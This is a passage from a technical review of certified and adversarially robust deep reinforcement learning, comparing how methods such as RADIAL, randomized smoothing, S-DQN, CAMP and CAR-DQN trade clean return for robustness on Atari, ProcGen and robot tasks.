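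Underfitting can also produce the pattern in the first table. Keshari trained PPO agents on Heist, another ProcGen game, for 8 million or 25 million steps. The agents trained for 8 million steps had a return of 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on new ones, compared with 6.94 and 3.00 for those trained for 25 million. The agents with less training did much worse on training levels and about the same on new ones, although they hadn't been regularized against memorization. The comparison isn't clean, because the longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, and the scores on new levels were close to chance. Still, it shows that a lower training return with an unchanged return on new levels is weak evidence of reduced memorization.

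Oikarinen and colleagues also varied the number of training levels on Fruitbot. On new levels, RADIAL-PPO did worse than PPO when trained on only 10 levels and was competitive with it when trained on more. Although the experiment covers only one game, this counts against the memorization explanation, because a regularizer that prevents memorization should help most with few training levels, where memorizing should be easiest.

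Switching to sampled actions lowered PPO's return on new Fruitbot levels by 1.46 points and RADIAL-PPO's by 3.90. The larger drop would be expected if RADIAL-PPO underfits by leaving more probability on inferior actions. Comparing the two policies' average entropy, which measures how evenly they spread probability over the actions, would help test this, but the paper doesn't report it. It would also help to stop PPO's training when its return on training levels matched RADIAL-PPO's, then compare the two on new levels.

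The RADIAL paper's standard errors don't capture variation between training runs, which makes all of these comparisons less certain. In Keshari's study, the returns of six PPO agents on new CoinRun levels had a standard deviation of about 0.8 with sampled actions, which is close to RADIAL-PPO's deficit of 0.85. Those agents trained for less time than the RADIAL paper's, and half of them used a different network design. On Fruitbot the standard deviation was about 1.0, so RADIAL-PPO's deficit of 2.45 is more likely to be real.

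### A certified agent without the loss on training levels

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, got a different result on CoinRun and Jumper with a method called SortRL. Instead of relying on bound propagation, SortRL uses a network whose design limits its sensitivity. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no action's score can change by more than ε. An action that leads by at least 2ε therefore stays on top, and the verifier needs only the scores on the unperturbed observation. The agent is trained to imitate a standard PPO agent on 100,000 recorded states, with an additional loss that widens the top action's lead.

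| Game | Levels | PPO, top action | PPO, sampled | SortRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Training | 8.31 | 9.27 | 8.40 |
| CoinRun | New | 6.65 | 7.99 | 7.33 |
| Jumper | Training | 8.69 | 8.90 | 9.10 |
| Jumper | New | 4.22 | 5.84 | 4.65 |

Nie and colleagues compared SortRL with PPO's top-action scores, which match those in the RADIAL paper, and concluded that robust training may improve clean return on some tasks. They suggest that most tasks favour smooth policies and that standard training doesn't find them. The evidence for a gain is weak, because SortRL's gains on new levels are at most about 1.5 standard errors and PPO with sampled actions scored higher than SortRL on new levels in both games. Still, SortRL avoided RADIAL-PPO's large losses on training levels when both agents took top actions, so robustness probably doesn't require those losses. Some of the difference could come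 from the quality of the PPO agent that SortRL imitated.

### Natural changes to the image

Unseen ProcGen levels come from the same generator as the training levels. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) instead tested Atari agents on altered images of the games they were trained on. The changes were simple and required no knowledge of the agent: adjusted brightness and contrast, compression artifacts, blur, a change of perspective, a rotation of a few degrees, and a shift of one or two pixels.

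The comparison covered standard double DQN (a common variant of DQN), SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN. Korkmaz measured the *impact* of each change as

$$\mathcal I=\frac{\text{clean return}-\text{return on altered images}}{\text{clean return}-\text{lowest possible return}}$$

An impact of 0 means that the agent lost nothing, and 1 means that it collapsed completely. The table gives averages over 10 runs:

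| Change | BankHeist: standard | SA-DQN | RADIAL | Pong: standard | SA-DQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
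| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

This table doesn't support Korkmaz's conclusion that standard agents are more robust than certified ones. Nearly every change ruined the performance of all three agents, and the largest advantage of a standard agent is 0.038, for compression on Pong. On BankHeist, blur barely affected SA-DQN, while the standard agent's performance collapsed. Korkmaz had used the same strengths of change against standard agents before, which explains why those agents did so badly.

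The claim is based on a second experiment that varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Across a wide range of strengths, the certified agents lost more than the standard ones. The difference was most striking for brightness, where adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel drove the certified agent's impact close to 1.0 but had a negligible effect on the standard agent.

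If these numbers are steps on the usual 8-bit scale, the smallest shift is about three times the training budget of 1/255, so the collapse doesn't contradict the agents' certificates, which cover changes of up to one step. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, warning that non-experts may read too much into words like "robustness" and listing brightness and contrast changes as future work.

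Surprisingly, training against small perturbations can make an agent more sensitive to brightness than no robust training. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) offers a possible reason. The smallest perturbations that fool adversarially trained agents are concentrated in low spatial frequencies, meaning broad, smooth changes across the image.

One possible explanation is that robust training pushes a network from features that subtract neighbouring pixels toward features that average them. A brightness shift doesn't change the difference between two pixels, but an attacker can change it by 2ε by raising one pixel and lowering the other. The average of the two changes by at most ε under attack, but it moves by the full amount of any brightness shift. Korkmaz's experiments don't establish that the networks make this change, and the explanation fits the compression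 results less well, because compression mainly removes fine detail.

Korkmaz's survey, *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the 2023 result as showing that certified agents generalize worse. The experiment found this for some altered images but did not test new levels. In ProcGen, RADIAL-PPO's return on new levels ranged from about the same as PPO's to roughly a tenth lower.

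Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, question how much Korkmaz's changes reveal about an attacker's options. A rotated or brightened frame still shows the same objects, and they found that defences using a diffusion model to reconstruct the likely original image can undo many of these changes. Other changes are large enough for a person to notice. These defences are a practical remedy, but they don't rebut the comparison between certified and standard training, because the diffusion model repairs the image before the policy receives it.

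## Randomized smoothing: noise lowers clean return, and training recovers part of it

Randomized smoothing needs only a network's outputs, whereas bound propagation needs access to every layer. The agent adds random noise to its observation many times, runs the policy on each noisy copy and combines the results into one action. A small perturbation shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the combined action only if the policy's actions on those copies were already divided. The guarantee is statistical, usually with 95% confidence, because the agent draws a finite number of copies.

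The agent adds this noise to its observations whether or not anyone is attacking it. A smoothed agent's clean return is therefore its return when it acts on accurate observations plus noise, and the noise can lower that return.

### A certified radius for one action

To smooth a Q-network by voting, the agent does the following at each step:

1. It draws many samples of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and adds each to the observation.
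2. It computes the Q-values for each noisy copy and notes which action ranks highest.
3. It takes the action with the most votes.

The verifier then computes a *certified radius* from p₁ and p₂, the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\bigr)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. No perturbation shorter than R can change the action. Length here is the square root of the sum of squared changes across components, whereas the usual perturbation budget limits the change to each component separately.

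Suppose σ is 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and 90 of 100 copies vote for "go" and 10 for "wait". The radius is 0.05 × 2.56, or 0.128. But 100 votes only estimate the true shares, so the verifier subtracts a margin of 0.122 from p₁ and adds it to p₂. The shares become 0.778 and 0.222, and the radius shrinks to 0.076. More copies would shrink the margin.

Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by 1/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.33. This certificate doesn't cover the usual Atari box, which allows that change, but it does cover changing one pixel by 19 brightness steps.

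When actions are continuous, the agent takes the median of the noisy copies' actions for each joint instead of counting votes. With σ = 0.2, a perturbation of length 0.1 can't push this median outside the 31st to 69th percentiles of the unattacked actions, before any allowance for sampling error. If those actions are normally distributed with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, the attacked action stays between 0.25 and 0.35. Robot inputs have few dimensions, so the guarantee can cover a whole box of perturbations. On Hopper, changing each of the 11 inputs by up to 0.075 gives a perturbation of length at most 0.25, which corresponds to the 11th and 89th percentiles at the same σ.

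The radius is proportional to σ as long as the votes stay the same. In the example, doubling σ to 0.2 would double the uncorrected radius from 0.128 to 0.256. But the extra noise hides detail that the network needs to rank the actions. If the vote falls to 60 against 40, the radius is only 0.051, which is smaller than it was before σ was doubled.

### CROP: smoothing agents after training

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) smoothed existing agents without training them further. It compared nine training methods, including standard DQN, both versions of SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN, training on noisy frames and two kinds of adversarial training. It tested all of them on Pong and Freeway except CARRL, which works only with small inputs.

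On Freeway, the two SA-DQN agents and RADIAL-DQN kept their clean return up to σ = 4.0, which is four times the full pixel range. Standard DQN tolerated much less noise, as did the agent trained on noisy frames and an adversarially trained agent. On Pong, Wu and colleagues recommend a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 for almost all methods.

The Freeway result is surprising because noise of that size hides the cars in any single copy. One possible explanation is that the agents averaged 10,000 copies per step, which recovers some information. Another is that the noise made them move up throughout the game.

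A larger σ did not always give a larger certified radius. At the highest noise levels on Freeway, the radius of the PGD-trained SA-DQN grew fastest, while RADIAL-DQN's fell slightly. In each Pong rally, the radius was small just after the ball started toward the opponent, when the agent's move hardly matters, and grew quickly as the ball came back.

Wu and colleagues average the Q-values of the copies instead of counting votes, so their formula, unlike voting, needs the range of possible Q-values, which they estimate from sampled games. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng show that with Q-values of 3 and −3, a σ of 0.1 and 100 copies, the radius is 0.086 if the range is −3.5 to 3.5, but 0.007 if it is −10 to 10. They warn that an estimated range that is too narrow would overstate the radius, but Wu and colleagues clip every Q-value to the estimated range, so the certificate remains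 valid for the clipped agent.

### S-DQN: a denoiser in front of the Q-network

Sun, Gao and Weng also smoothed earlier agents without retraining them, using σ = 0.1 on Pong and Freeway and 0.05 on RoadRunner. They then trained S-DQN, their own method, on top of the same agents. The table gives clean returns:

| Game | Base agent | Unsmoothed | Smoothed without training | S-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
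| Pong | Standard DQN | 21.0 | −20.8 | 20.4 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | Standard DQN | 34.0 | 22.2 | 34.0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 32.6 | 22.2 | 33.0 |
| RoadRunner | Standard DQN | 48,320 | 29,640 | 47,480 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 46,680 | 18,520 | 44,560 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 39,620 | 13,420 | 39,380 |

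Smoothing without further training reduced every agent's score on Pong to about −21, the lowest possible, and lowered standard DQN's clean return on RoadRunner by 39%. The Pong noise was at least three times what Wu and colleagues recommend, so the Pong scores apply to S-DQN's noise level and are not the best the older agents could do.

On Freeway, all three smoothed agents and a smoothed WocaR-DQN scored 22.2 with a standard deviation of 2.2. Four differently trained networks are unlikely to match so exactly unless they behave the same way. Their score is close to the 21.75 of the fully certified Freeway agent that may have learned to hold the joystick up. If noise makes these agents move up throughout, the clean return in *CROP* could stay flat even if they can no longer detect the cars.

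S-DQN places a second network, a *denoiser*, between the noisy frame and a Q-network that has already learned the game. Training changes only the denoiser. Its loss has two parts, the average squared difference between the denoised and noise-free frames and the usual DQN error. In the DQN error, Q(s, a) is computed from the denoised frame and the target from a noise-free one.

The method needs the denoiser to work. When Sun, Gao and Weng trained S-DQN without it, the agents scored −21.0 on Pong, 0.0 on Freeway and 960 on RoadRunner.

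With the denoiser, S-DQN recovered nearly all of its base agent's clean return, so most of the remaining loss comes from the base agent. S-DQN built on standard DQN lost 1.7% on RoadRunner, well within the variation between episodes. S-DQN built on SA-DQN had the same 4-point loss on Freeway as SA-DQN itself. Each setting had only one trained agent, and the evaluations under attack used only five episodes.

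Raising σ shows where the recovery stops. Each cell gives S-DQN's clean return and its return under an attack of 0.03 on every pixel, or about 7.7/255, starting from standard DQN:

| σ | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.0 / −20.8 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 45,180 / 0 |
| 0.05 | 21.0 / 18.6 | 33.6 / 6.8 | 47,480 / 0 |
| 0.1 | 20.4 / 20.2 | 34.0 / 28.0 | 39,200 / 620 |
| 0.15 | 18.8 / 17.6 | 26.4 / 25.2 | 16,860 / 4,680 |

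On Pong and Freeway, σ = 0.1 gives high returns with and without the attack. No σ does so on RoadRunner, where even the agent with the largest σ keeps little of its return under attack and loses 65% of its clean return.

### Smoothing and bound-based training at the same budget

Sun, Gao and Weng tested all their Atari agents under one protocol, so the smoothed agents can be compared directly with SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN. The next table gives returns averaged over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, scaled so that 1 is standard DQN's clean return and 0 is the lowest score. The smoothed agents faced a stronger version of PGD that takes their noise into account. At a budget of 0.05, ordinary PGD cut S-DQN's return by 23.6% on average, while the stronger version cut it by 61.8%.

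| Agent | Clean | Attack, 0.01 | Attack, 0.03 | Attack, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 0.949 | 0.825 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.337 | 0.210 |
| RADIAL-DQN, smoothed without training | 0.310 | 0.295 | 0.264 | 0.240 |
| S-DQN from standard DQN | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.601 | 0.377 |
| S-DQN from RADIAL-DQN | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.830 | 0.735 |

RADIAL-DQN lost two thirds of its clean return when smoothed without further training, and it gained almost no robustness, even under the largest attack. S-DQN built from standard DQN lost 1% of clean return, compared with 5% for SA-DQN and 7% for RADIAL-DQN. It was less robust than RADIAL-DQN under attacks of size 0.01 and more robust at 0.03 and 0.05. Those two larger sizes far exceed the attack budget used to train SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, which is about 0.004 on this scale.

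On Freeway, S-DQN's certificates cover smaller whole-frame changes on average than SA-DQN's. S-DQN built from standard DQN had an average certified radius of 0.077, which is about a quarter of one brightness step per pixel when spread over an 84 × 84 frame. SA-DQN loses 11.8% of clean return on Freeway, but its bounds certify every action against a full step on every pixel.

To match that box, smoothing would need a radius of 0.33. With 100 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies only 1.16σ, so σ would have to be at least 0.28. With 10,000 copies, a unanimous vote certifies 2.25σ, so σ would have to be about 0.15. At that noise level, S-DQN lost 22% of its clean return on Freeway and 65% on RoadRunner. More copies per step might recover some of the loss, since S-DQN's clean return on Pong rose from 20.4 with 5 copies to 21.0 with 100. Even so, for certificates at 1/255 on these games, bound-based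 training looks like it loses clearly less clean return than smoothing.

Smoothing also makes the agent slower to run. On Pong, 100 copies took 0.115 seconds per step, about 27 times as long as one copy. The clean returns above seem to come from only 5 copies, because the Pong score of 20.4 matches that setting. Five copies can't certify anything at 95% confidence, even if they all agree.

### S-PPO: training the smoothed policy on robots

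PPO agents tolerate Gaussian noise better than DQN agents do, so S-PPO needs no denoiser. Sun, Gao and Weng apply median smoothing while the agent gathers experience, and again when PPO computes the ratio of new to old action probabilities. The loss is otherwise the ordinary PPO loss. The robot therefore learns to walk from the same kind of noisy observations it will have at test time.

The table gives clean returns with σ = 0.2. The Hopper and Walker2d rows report the median agent of 15.

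| Robot | Standard PPO | PPO smoothed without training | S-PPO | S-PPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3321 | 3211 | 3583 | −7.9% |
| Walker2d | 4301 | 3582 | 4552 | −5.8% |
| Humanoid | 4913 | 4875 | 6956 | −41.6% |
| Ant | 6141 | 6106 | 5654 | 7.9% |
| HalfCheetah | 5371 | 5272 | 5140 | 4.3% |

S-PPO gained on Hopper and Humanoid and lost on HalfCheetah, as SA-PPO did in its own paper and in the re-runs. Because the two methods are quite different, their similar results support the explanation that robust agents gain mainly by falling less often. The results also suggest that the gains on robots come from learning a less sensitive policy, not from certified bounds themselves.

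On Walker2d, S-PPO combined with SA-PPO's penalty had a clean return of 4566 and a lowest return of 4026 under four attacks, compared with 4329 and 718 for SA-PPO without smoothing. The combination worked less well on Hopper, where its clean return was 2894, 12.9% below standard PPO's, and its lowest return under attack was 1523.

In the same study, the unsmoothed SA-PPO baseline trained with gradient search scored 2772 on Hopper, 16.5% below standard PPO, so SA-PPO's gain on that robot is less dependable than the other three papers suggest. The unsmoothed RADIAL-PPO baseline scored 2221 on Walker2d, consistent with the low result that Li and colleagues found but not with the high one in the method's own paper.

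### Certified return

Smoothing can also certify the return of a whole episode. The verifier plays many episodes without an attacker, adding fresh noise with standard deviation σ at each step, and records the returns. An attacker with a budget of ε per step has a total budget of ε√H over H steps. The median return under attack is then at least the Φ(−ε√H/σ) quantile of the unattacked returns, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

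For Freeway with σ = 0.1 and 2,500 steps, a budget of 0.001 lowers the certified median return to the 31st percentile of sampled returns, and a budget of 0.005 lowers it to the 0.6th percentile, close to the worst episodes in the sample. At these budgets, Sun, Gao and Weng report certified returns on Freeway of 31 and 28 for S-DQN, and 13 and 9 for standard DQN smoothed without further training.

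These budgets are tiny. A perturbation of length 0.005 can change one pixel by little more than one brightness step, or the whole frame by about a sixty-fifth of a step. The agent in this calculation also acts on a single noisy copy at each time step, without voting. On Pong, S-DQN scored 18.2 with one copy and 21.0 with 100, so the certified agent has a lower clean return than the one that votes.

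On RoadRunner, where σ is 0.05, a budget of 0.005 would require a percentile below one in a million. A sample of 1,000 episodes is too small to estimate that, so S-DQN's published bound of 18,001 is in effect the worst episode observed. Wu and colleagues note the same limit on the budget this method can certify.

They also note that the method assumes an attacker who can't react to the noise as the episode unfolds. Their alternative searches every sequence of actions that the certified radii leave possible. This is much like the exhaustive search by Oikarinen and colleagues, and the number of trajectories grows just as rapidly. The search gives an absolute lower bound, but only for one starting state in a deterministic game. Each state that the attacker can affect adds a 5% chance of error, so with ten such states the confidence falls to about 60%.

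A later proof by Kumar, Levine and Feizi covers attackers who react during the episode. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compute a *certified expected return*, a lower bound on the average return against any attacker with a given total budget for the episode. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its noisy episodes in a win-or-lose game, with σ = 0.1. An attacker with a total budget of 0.1 cannot push the win rate below Φ(1.28 − 1), or 61%. With a budget of 0.2, the guarantee falls to 24%.

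Clean return and certified return can change independently. If training raised the win rate under noise from 90% to 98%, the guaranteed win rate at a budget of 0.1 would rise from 61% to 85%, while the win rate on accurate frames without noise might not change.

CAMP trains a DQN for a larger certified radius by widening the gap between the top two Q-values on noisy observations. Wang and colleagues found that adding such a loss directly to DQN inflates the Q-values, as the fixed margin does in SA-DQN. They therefore train two networks, as RS-DQN does. The reference network learns the returns with the ordinary loss, and the primary network learns to choose the same actions while widening the gap. On Atari, they trained the reference network for 10 million steps, then copied it and trained the copy for another million.

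The largest gain came on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. With five past observations as input and σ = 0.4, CAMP's certified expected return was twice that of an agent trained only on noisy observations, for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains on Pong, Freeway and BankHeist were smaller. CAMP trained for a million more steps than the baseline's 10 million, which may account for some of these gains. CAMP also took about twice as long to train on most tasks, for example 27.9 GPU-hours instead of 12.7 on a one-round version of Pong.

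To check the effect on ordinary performance, Wang and colleagues trained agents with σ = 0 and compared their returns. Both methods score low on Freeway because the agents played a harder mode of the game.

| Task | DQN | CAMP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, one observation | 199.94 | 200.00 | 0.0% |
| CartPole, five observations | 199.50 | 195.81 | 1.8% |
| Pong, one round | 0.90 | 0.91 | −1.1% |
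| Freeway, hard mode | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.0% |

These differences are small, but they measure only how much the gap-widening loss lowers clean return. The agents with the doubled certificates trained with noise, under which S-DQN lost most of its clean return as σ grew. The CAMP experiments compare against training on noisy observations and NoisyNet, which puts noise in the network's weights, but not against S-DQN. It therefore remains open whether a wider gap or a denoiser preserves more return at the same noise level.

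## Must a robust policy give up return? The CAR-DQN argument

A measured clean-return cost may arise because no policy for the task can be robust and also earn the best return, or because training missed a policy that does both. Zhang and colleagues gave an example of the first case. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, the paper that introduced CAR-DQN (Consistent Adversarial Robust DQN), argues that such cases are rare and that the best clean policy is normally also the most robust one.

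### Three states and an adversary that can show any of them

The example has three states in a ring and two actions. Action 1 stays in the current state, and action 2 moves on to the next one, from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The agent earns one point for leaving state 1 and one point for staying in state 2 or 3. Every other step earns nothing. (The paper's appendix lists some transitions differently, apparently by misprint, since this reading reproduces its published values.)

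With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The best clean policy achieves this from any starting state by leaving state 1 and then staying put.

The adversary may replace any state with any other. In state 1 it shows state 2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In states 2 and 3 it shows state 1, so the agent moves on and again earns nothing. The best clean policy therefore scores 0 under attack.

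An agent that flips a coin to choose its action in every state earns half a point per step on average, for a discounted return of 50, with or without the adversary. The table gives discounted returns from states 1, 2 and 3.

| Policy | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Leave state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Flip a coin | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
| Always stay | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 |
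| Always move | 33.7 / 33.0 / 33.3 | 33.7 / 33.0 / 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 / 65.9 / 63.4 | 60.7 / 65.9 / 63.4 |

The coin-flipper gives up half of the clean return for its robustness, which is more than necessary. The policy in the last row does better from every starting state. It is not in the paper, but it follows from the same equations.

The adversary can show state 1 at every step, which makes any policy act as if it ignored its observations. No policy can therefore do better under attack than the best policy that ignores them. A policy that ignores its observations and stays with probability p earns an average of 100(1 + p)/3 over the three starting states. This is at most 66.7, so the policy with the best average return under attack still has a clean-return cost of one third.

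### No policy is best in every state

In an ordinary environment, some policy is at least as good as every other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues use the ring to show that such a policy may not exist under attack.

An *optimal robust policy* would have to match the 100 that the always-stay policy earns from states 2 and 3, which requires staying with certainty in both. It would also have to match the coin-flipper's 50 from state 1, so it would sometimes have to leave that state. But then, whenever the agent is in state 2 or 3, the adversary can show it state 1, and the agent will sometimes move when it should stay. Its return from those states drops below 100, so no optimal robust policy exists, and a designer has to decide which starting states matter more.

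The proof covers only policies that choose an action from the current observation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies with memory might behave differently, and in the ring they do if the agent can see its own rewards and the adversary can't alter them. The agent ignores its observations and stays once. If it earns a point, it is in state 2 or 3 and keeps staying. If it earns nothing, it is in state 1, so it moves once and then stays. This policy earns 100 from states 2 and 3 and 99 from state 1, with or without the adversary. Much of the lost return in the example thus comes from not allowing the agent any memory.

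### The consistency assumption

The adversary in the ring is powerful because it can disguise a state as one that calls for the opposite action. The CAR-DQN argument assumes that an attacker can't alter an observation enough to change which actions are optimal. Under this *consistency assumption*, for every state s, every observation in the perturbation set B(s) has the same optimal actions as s under Q*, the Q-values of optimal play.

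If the assumption holds, the agent that follows Q* is the optimal robust policy, for a simple reason:

1. The agent sees ν(s) and takes an action that is optimal for ν(s). By assumption, that action is also optimal for the true state s.
2. The agent therefore acts optimally at every step, and its return under attack equals the best possible clean return.
3. No other policy can do better under attack, because the adversary always has the option of leaving the observations alone.

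A robust policy then need not give up any clean return. The published proof is longer. It defines an operator that updates Q-values as the ordinary DQN target does, except that an adversary picks the observation the agent uses to choose its next action. Under the assumption, Q* is a fixed point of this operator, meaning the update leaves it unchanged.

The ordinary update shrinks the distance between any two sets of Q-values, so repeating it leads to Q*, but the adversarial update doesn't always shrink that distance. For environments whose rewards and transitions change smoothly with the state, the paper proves that repeated adversarial updates end within 2γεL/(1 − γ) of Q*, where L measures how sharply the environment changes. At γ = 0.99 that bound is 198εL, which may not be small.

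### Where the assumption holds and where it fails

Taken literally, the assumption is very strong. Suppose the states form a connected space, such as all possible postures of a robot. A chain of steps, each shorter than ε, links any two postures. The assumption makes the optimal actions the same at both ends of each step, so the same actions must be optimal in every posture.

The assumption can therefore hold for an interesting task only if states that call for different actions are more than ε apart. Atari games with an attack budget of 1/255 probably come close to meeting this condition. When a car or a ball moves, some pixels usually change by much more than one step of brightness, so an attacker with that budget can't make one game situation look like another. The paper's evidence includes frames where a perturbation changes a DQN's choice but not the best action. Nobody can compute Q*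 for these games, so the claim that the best action stays the same rests on judging what a good player would do. That judgement seems safe for such small changes, but less so at budgets such as 25/255, especially for faint objects.

The paper also includes a theorem that every state violating the assumption lies within ε of a tie between two equally good actions or of a point where Q* jumps. The paper concludes that these states occupy a volume of about ε^d, where d is the number of input components. This volume would be negligible for images.

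That figure is right when there are finitely many ties. In a connected space with continuous Q-values, however, the ties usually form a whole boundary between regions where different actions are best. If a unit square is split down the middle between two actions and ε = 0.01, the violating states form a strip 0.02 wide that covers 2% of the area, whereas a single tie point would affect only 0.04%. The strip would still cover 2% of the volume if the space had more dimensions.

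One of the paper's environments shows the effect a small violation can have. The state is a position s between −1 and 1. Moving right earns s and moving left earns −s, so the best policy is to move away from the middle and stay at the end it reaches. Let each move cover 0.01 and let the adversary shift the observed position by up to 0.02.

An agent that starts at 0.005 should earn a discounted return of 63.1. The adversary shows it a position left of the middle, so it moves left, to −0.005. The adversary then shows it a position on the right, and it moves back. The agent alternates between these two positions forever, losing 0.005 at each step, so its discounted return is −0.5. The same attack works from every start within 0.02 of the middle, which is 2% of the line, but the agent loses nothing from the other 98%.

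So a violation can occupy a tiny volume and still cause severe losses in the states it covers. If episodes start anywhere on the line, the average loss is small and the best clean policy is still a good choice. The average loss would be much larger in a task that keeps returning the agent to such a boundary. Balancing a pole may be one such task, since the correct push changes direction as the pole passes through the vertical.

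The 2025 extension, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, replaces the assumption with a new model, the *intrinsic* state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which the adversary may use only observations that have the same optimal actions as the true state. The theorem then holds by construction. Whether real attackers obey this restriction remains an open question, and the paper's claim that the difference is negligible relies on the same argument about volume.

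### A small average error can leave a fragile agent

If following Q* is robust, a standard DQN's collapse under attack needs explaining, because DQN tries to learn Q*. The CAR-DQN group argues that DQN keeps the average error small, while robustness depends on the largest error.

On the same line from −1 to 1, with returns of at most 100, suppose a network has learned Q* perfectly except in slots a millionth wide, spaced 0.01 apart, where it underestimates the better action's value by 100. The slots cover one state in 10,000, so the average error for that action is 0.01. The agent almost never makes a mistake on accurate observations. But every position lies within 0.01 of a slot, so an adversary with a budget of 0.01 can make the agent choose the wrong action at every step.

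The paper proves the general result that, for every usual way of averaging the error, including the mean absolute error and the root mean square, some function has an arbitrarily small error but can be attacked in every state. But if the largest error is small, only states close to where the best action changes are vulnerable. The theorem shows that fragile functions exist, not that DQN training finds them, though the failures of standard DQNs at a perturbation of 1/255 suggest that it finds similar ones.

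Q* is unknown, so DQN can't measure its distance from Q* during training and reduces the *Bellman error*, the gap between Q(s, a) and its training target. If the largest Bellman error over all states and actions is δ, every Q-value is within δ/(1 − γ) of the correct one, or 100δ at γ = 0.99. A small average Bellman error doesn't guarantee this, so the paper proposes minimizing the largest error instead.

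### The loss that CAR-DQN trains on

The true maximum runs over every state, including perturbed frames that the game never produces. For such a frame there is no reward and no next state, and so no target. CAR-DQN borrows the target from the accurate frame and asks the network to match it everywhere in the box. For a batch of stored steps, the loss is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, e_i,\qquad e_i=\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Bigl|\,r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s_i',a')-Q(\hat s,a_i)\Bigr|,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{\,e_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\,e_j/\lambda}}$$

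Here e_i is the worst error for step i within its perturbation box, and Q̄ is the older copy of the network that DQN uses for targets. The weights α are larger for steps with larger errors. As λ approaches 0, only the worst step in the batch counts, and as λ grows, the loss approaches a plain average. In practice, a Huber loss, which is smooth near zero, replaces the absolute value. Borrowing the target adds its own error, which the paper bounds by a multiple of ε in smooth environments.

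In the toy network at ε = 0.1, suppose the target for "go" is 2.3 and the network's value on the accurate input is 2.2, so the ordinary error is 0.1. Under perturbation, the actual range of the value is 1.8 to 2.6, so the worst error is 0.5. Interval bounds give a wider range, 1.6 to 2.8, and a worst error of 0.7. Like SA-DQN, CAR-DQN has one version that estimates the maximum by PGD and one that uses bounds, which for CAR-DQN are interval bounds.

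CAR-DQN uses a single loss that trains the network to output the correct value over the whole box. Unlike SA-DQN, it has no separate penalty or margin, which gives training less incentive to preserve a mistake or inflate a gap.

A similar loss, the upper-bound loss of Oikarinen and colleagues, had already failed on Freeway. Unlike that loss, CAR-DQN's doesn't square the error or penalize the width of the other actions' ranges, and it weights the steps in the batch unequally. At least one of these changes must matter a lot, since CAR-DQN learns to play Freeway well, but no published experiment tests them separately.

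### Clean and attacked returns on Atari

The CAR-DQN group started every robust agent from a standard agent that Zhang and colleagues had trained for 6 million steps and released, then trained it for another 4.5 million. Each cell gives the clean return and the return under a ten-step PGD attack with the usual budget of 1/255. The column for CAR-DQN with interval bounds comes from the paper's ablation experiments, which vary one part of the method at a time. RADIAL-DQN's scores on Freeway and RoadRunner come from its own paper.

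| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 33.9 / 0.0 | 1317.2 / 22.2 | 41,492 / 0 |
| SA-DQN (PGD) | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.6 / 23.4 | 1248.8 / 965.8 | 33,380 / 20,482 |
| CAR-DQN (PGD) | 21.0 / 21.0 | 34.0 / 33.7 | 1307.0 / 1243.2 | 49,700 / 43,286 |
| SA-DQN (convex) | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1236.0 / 1232.2 | 46,372 / 44,960 |
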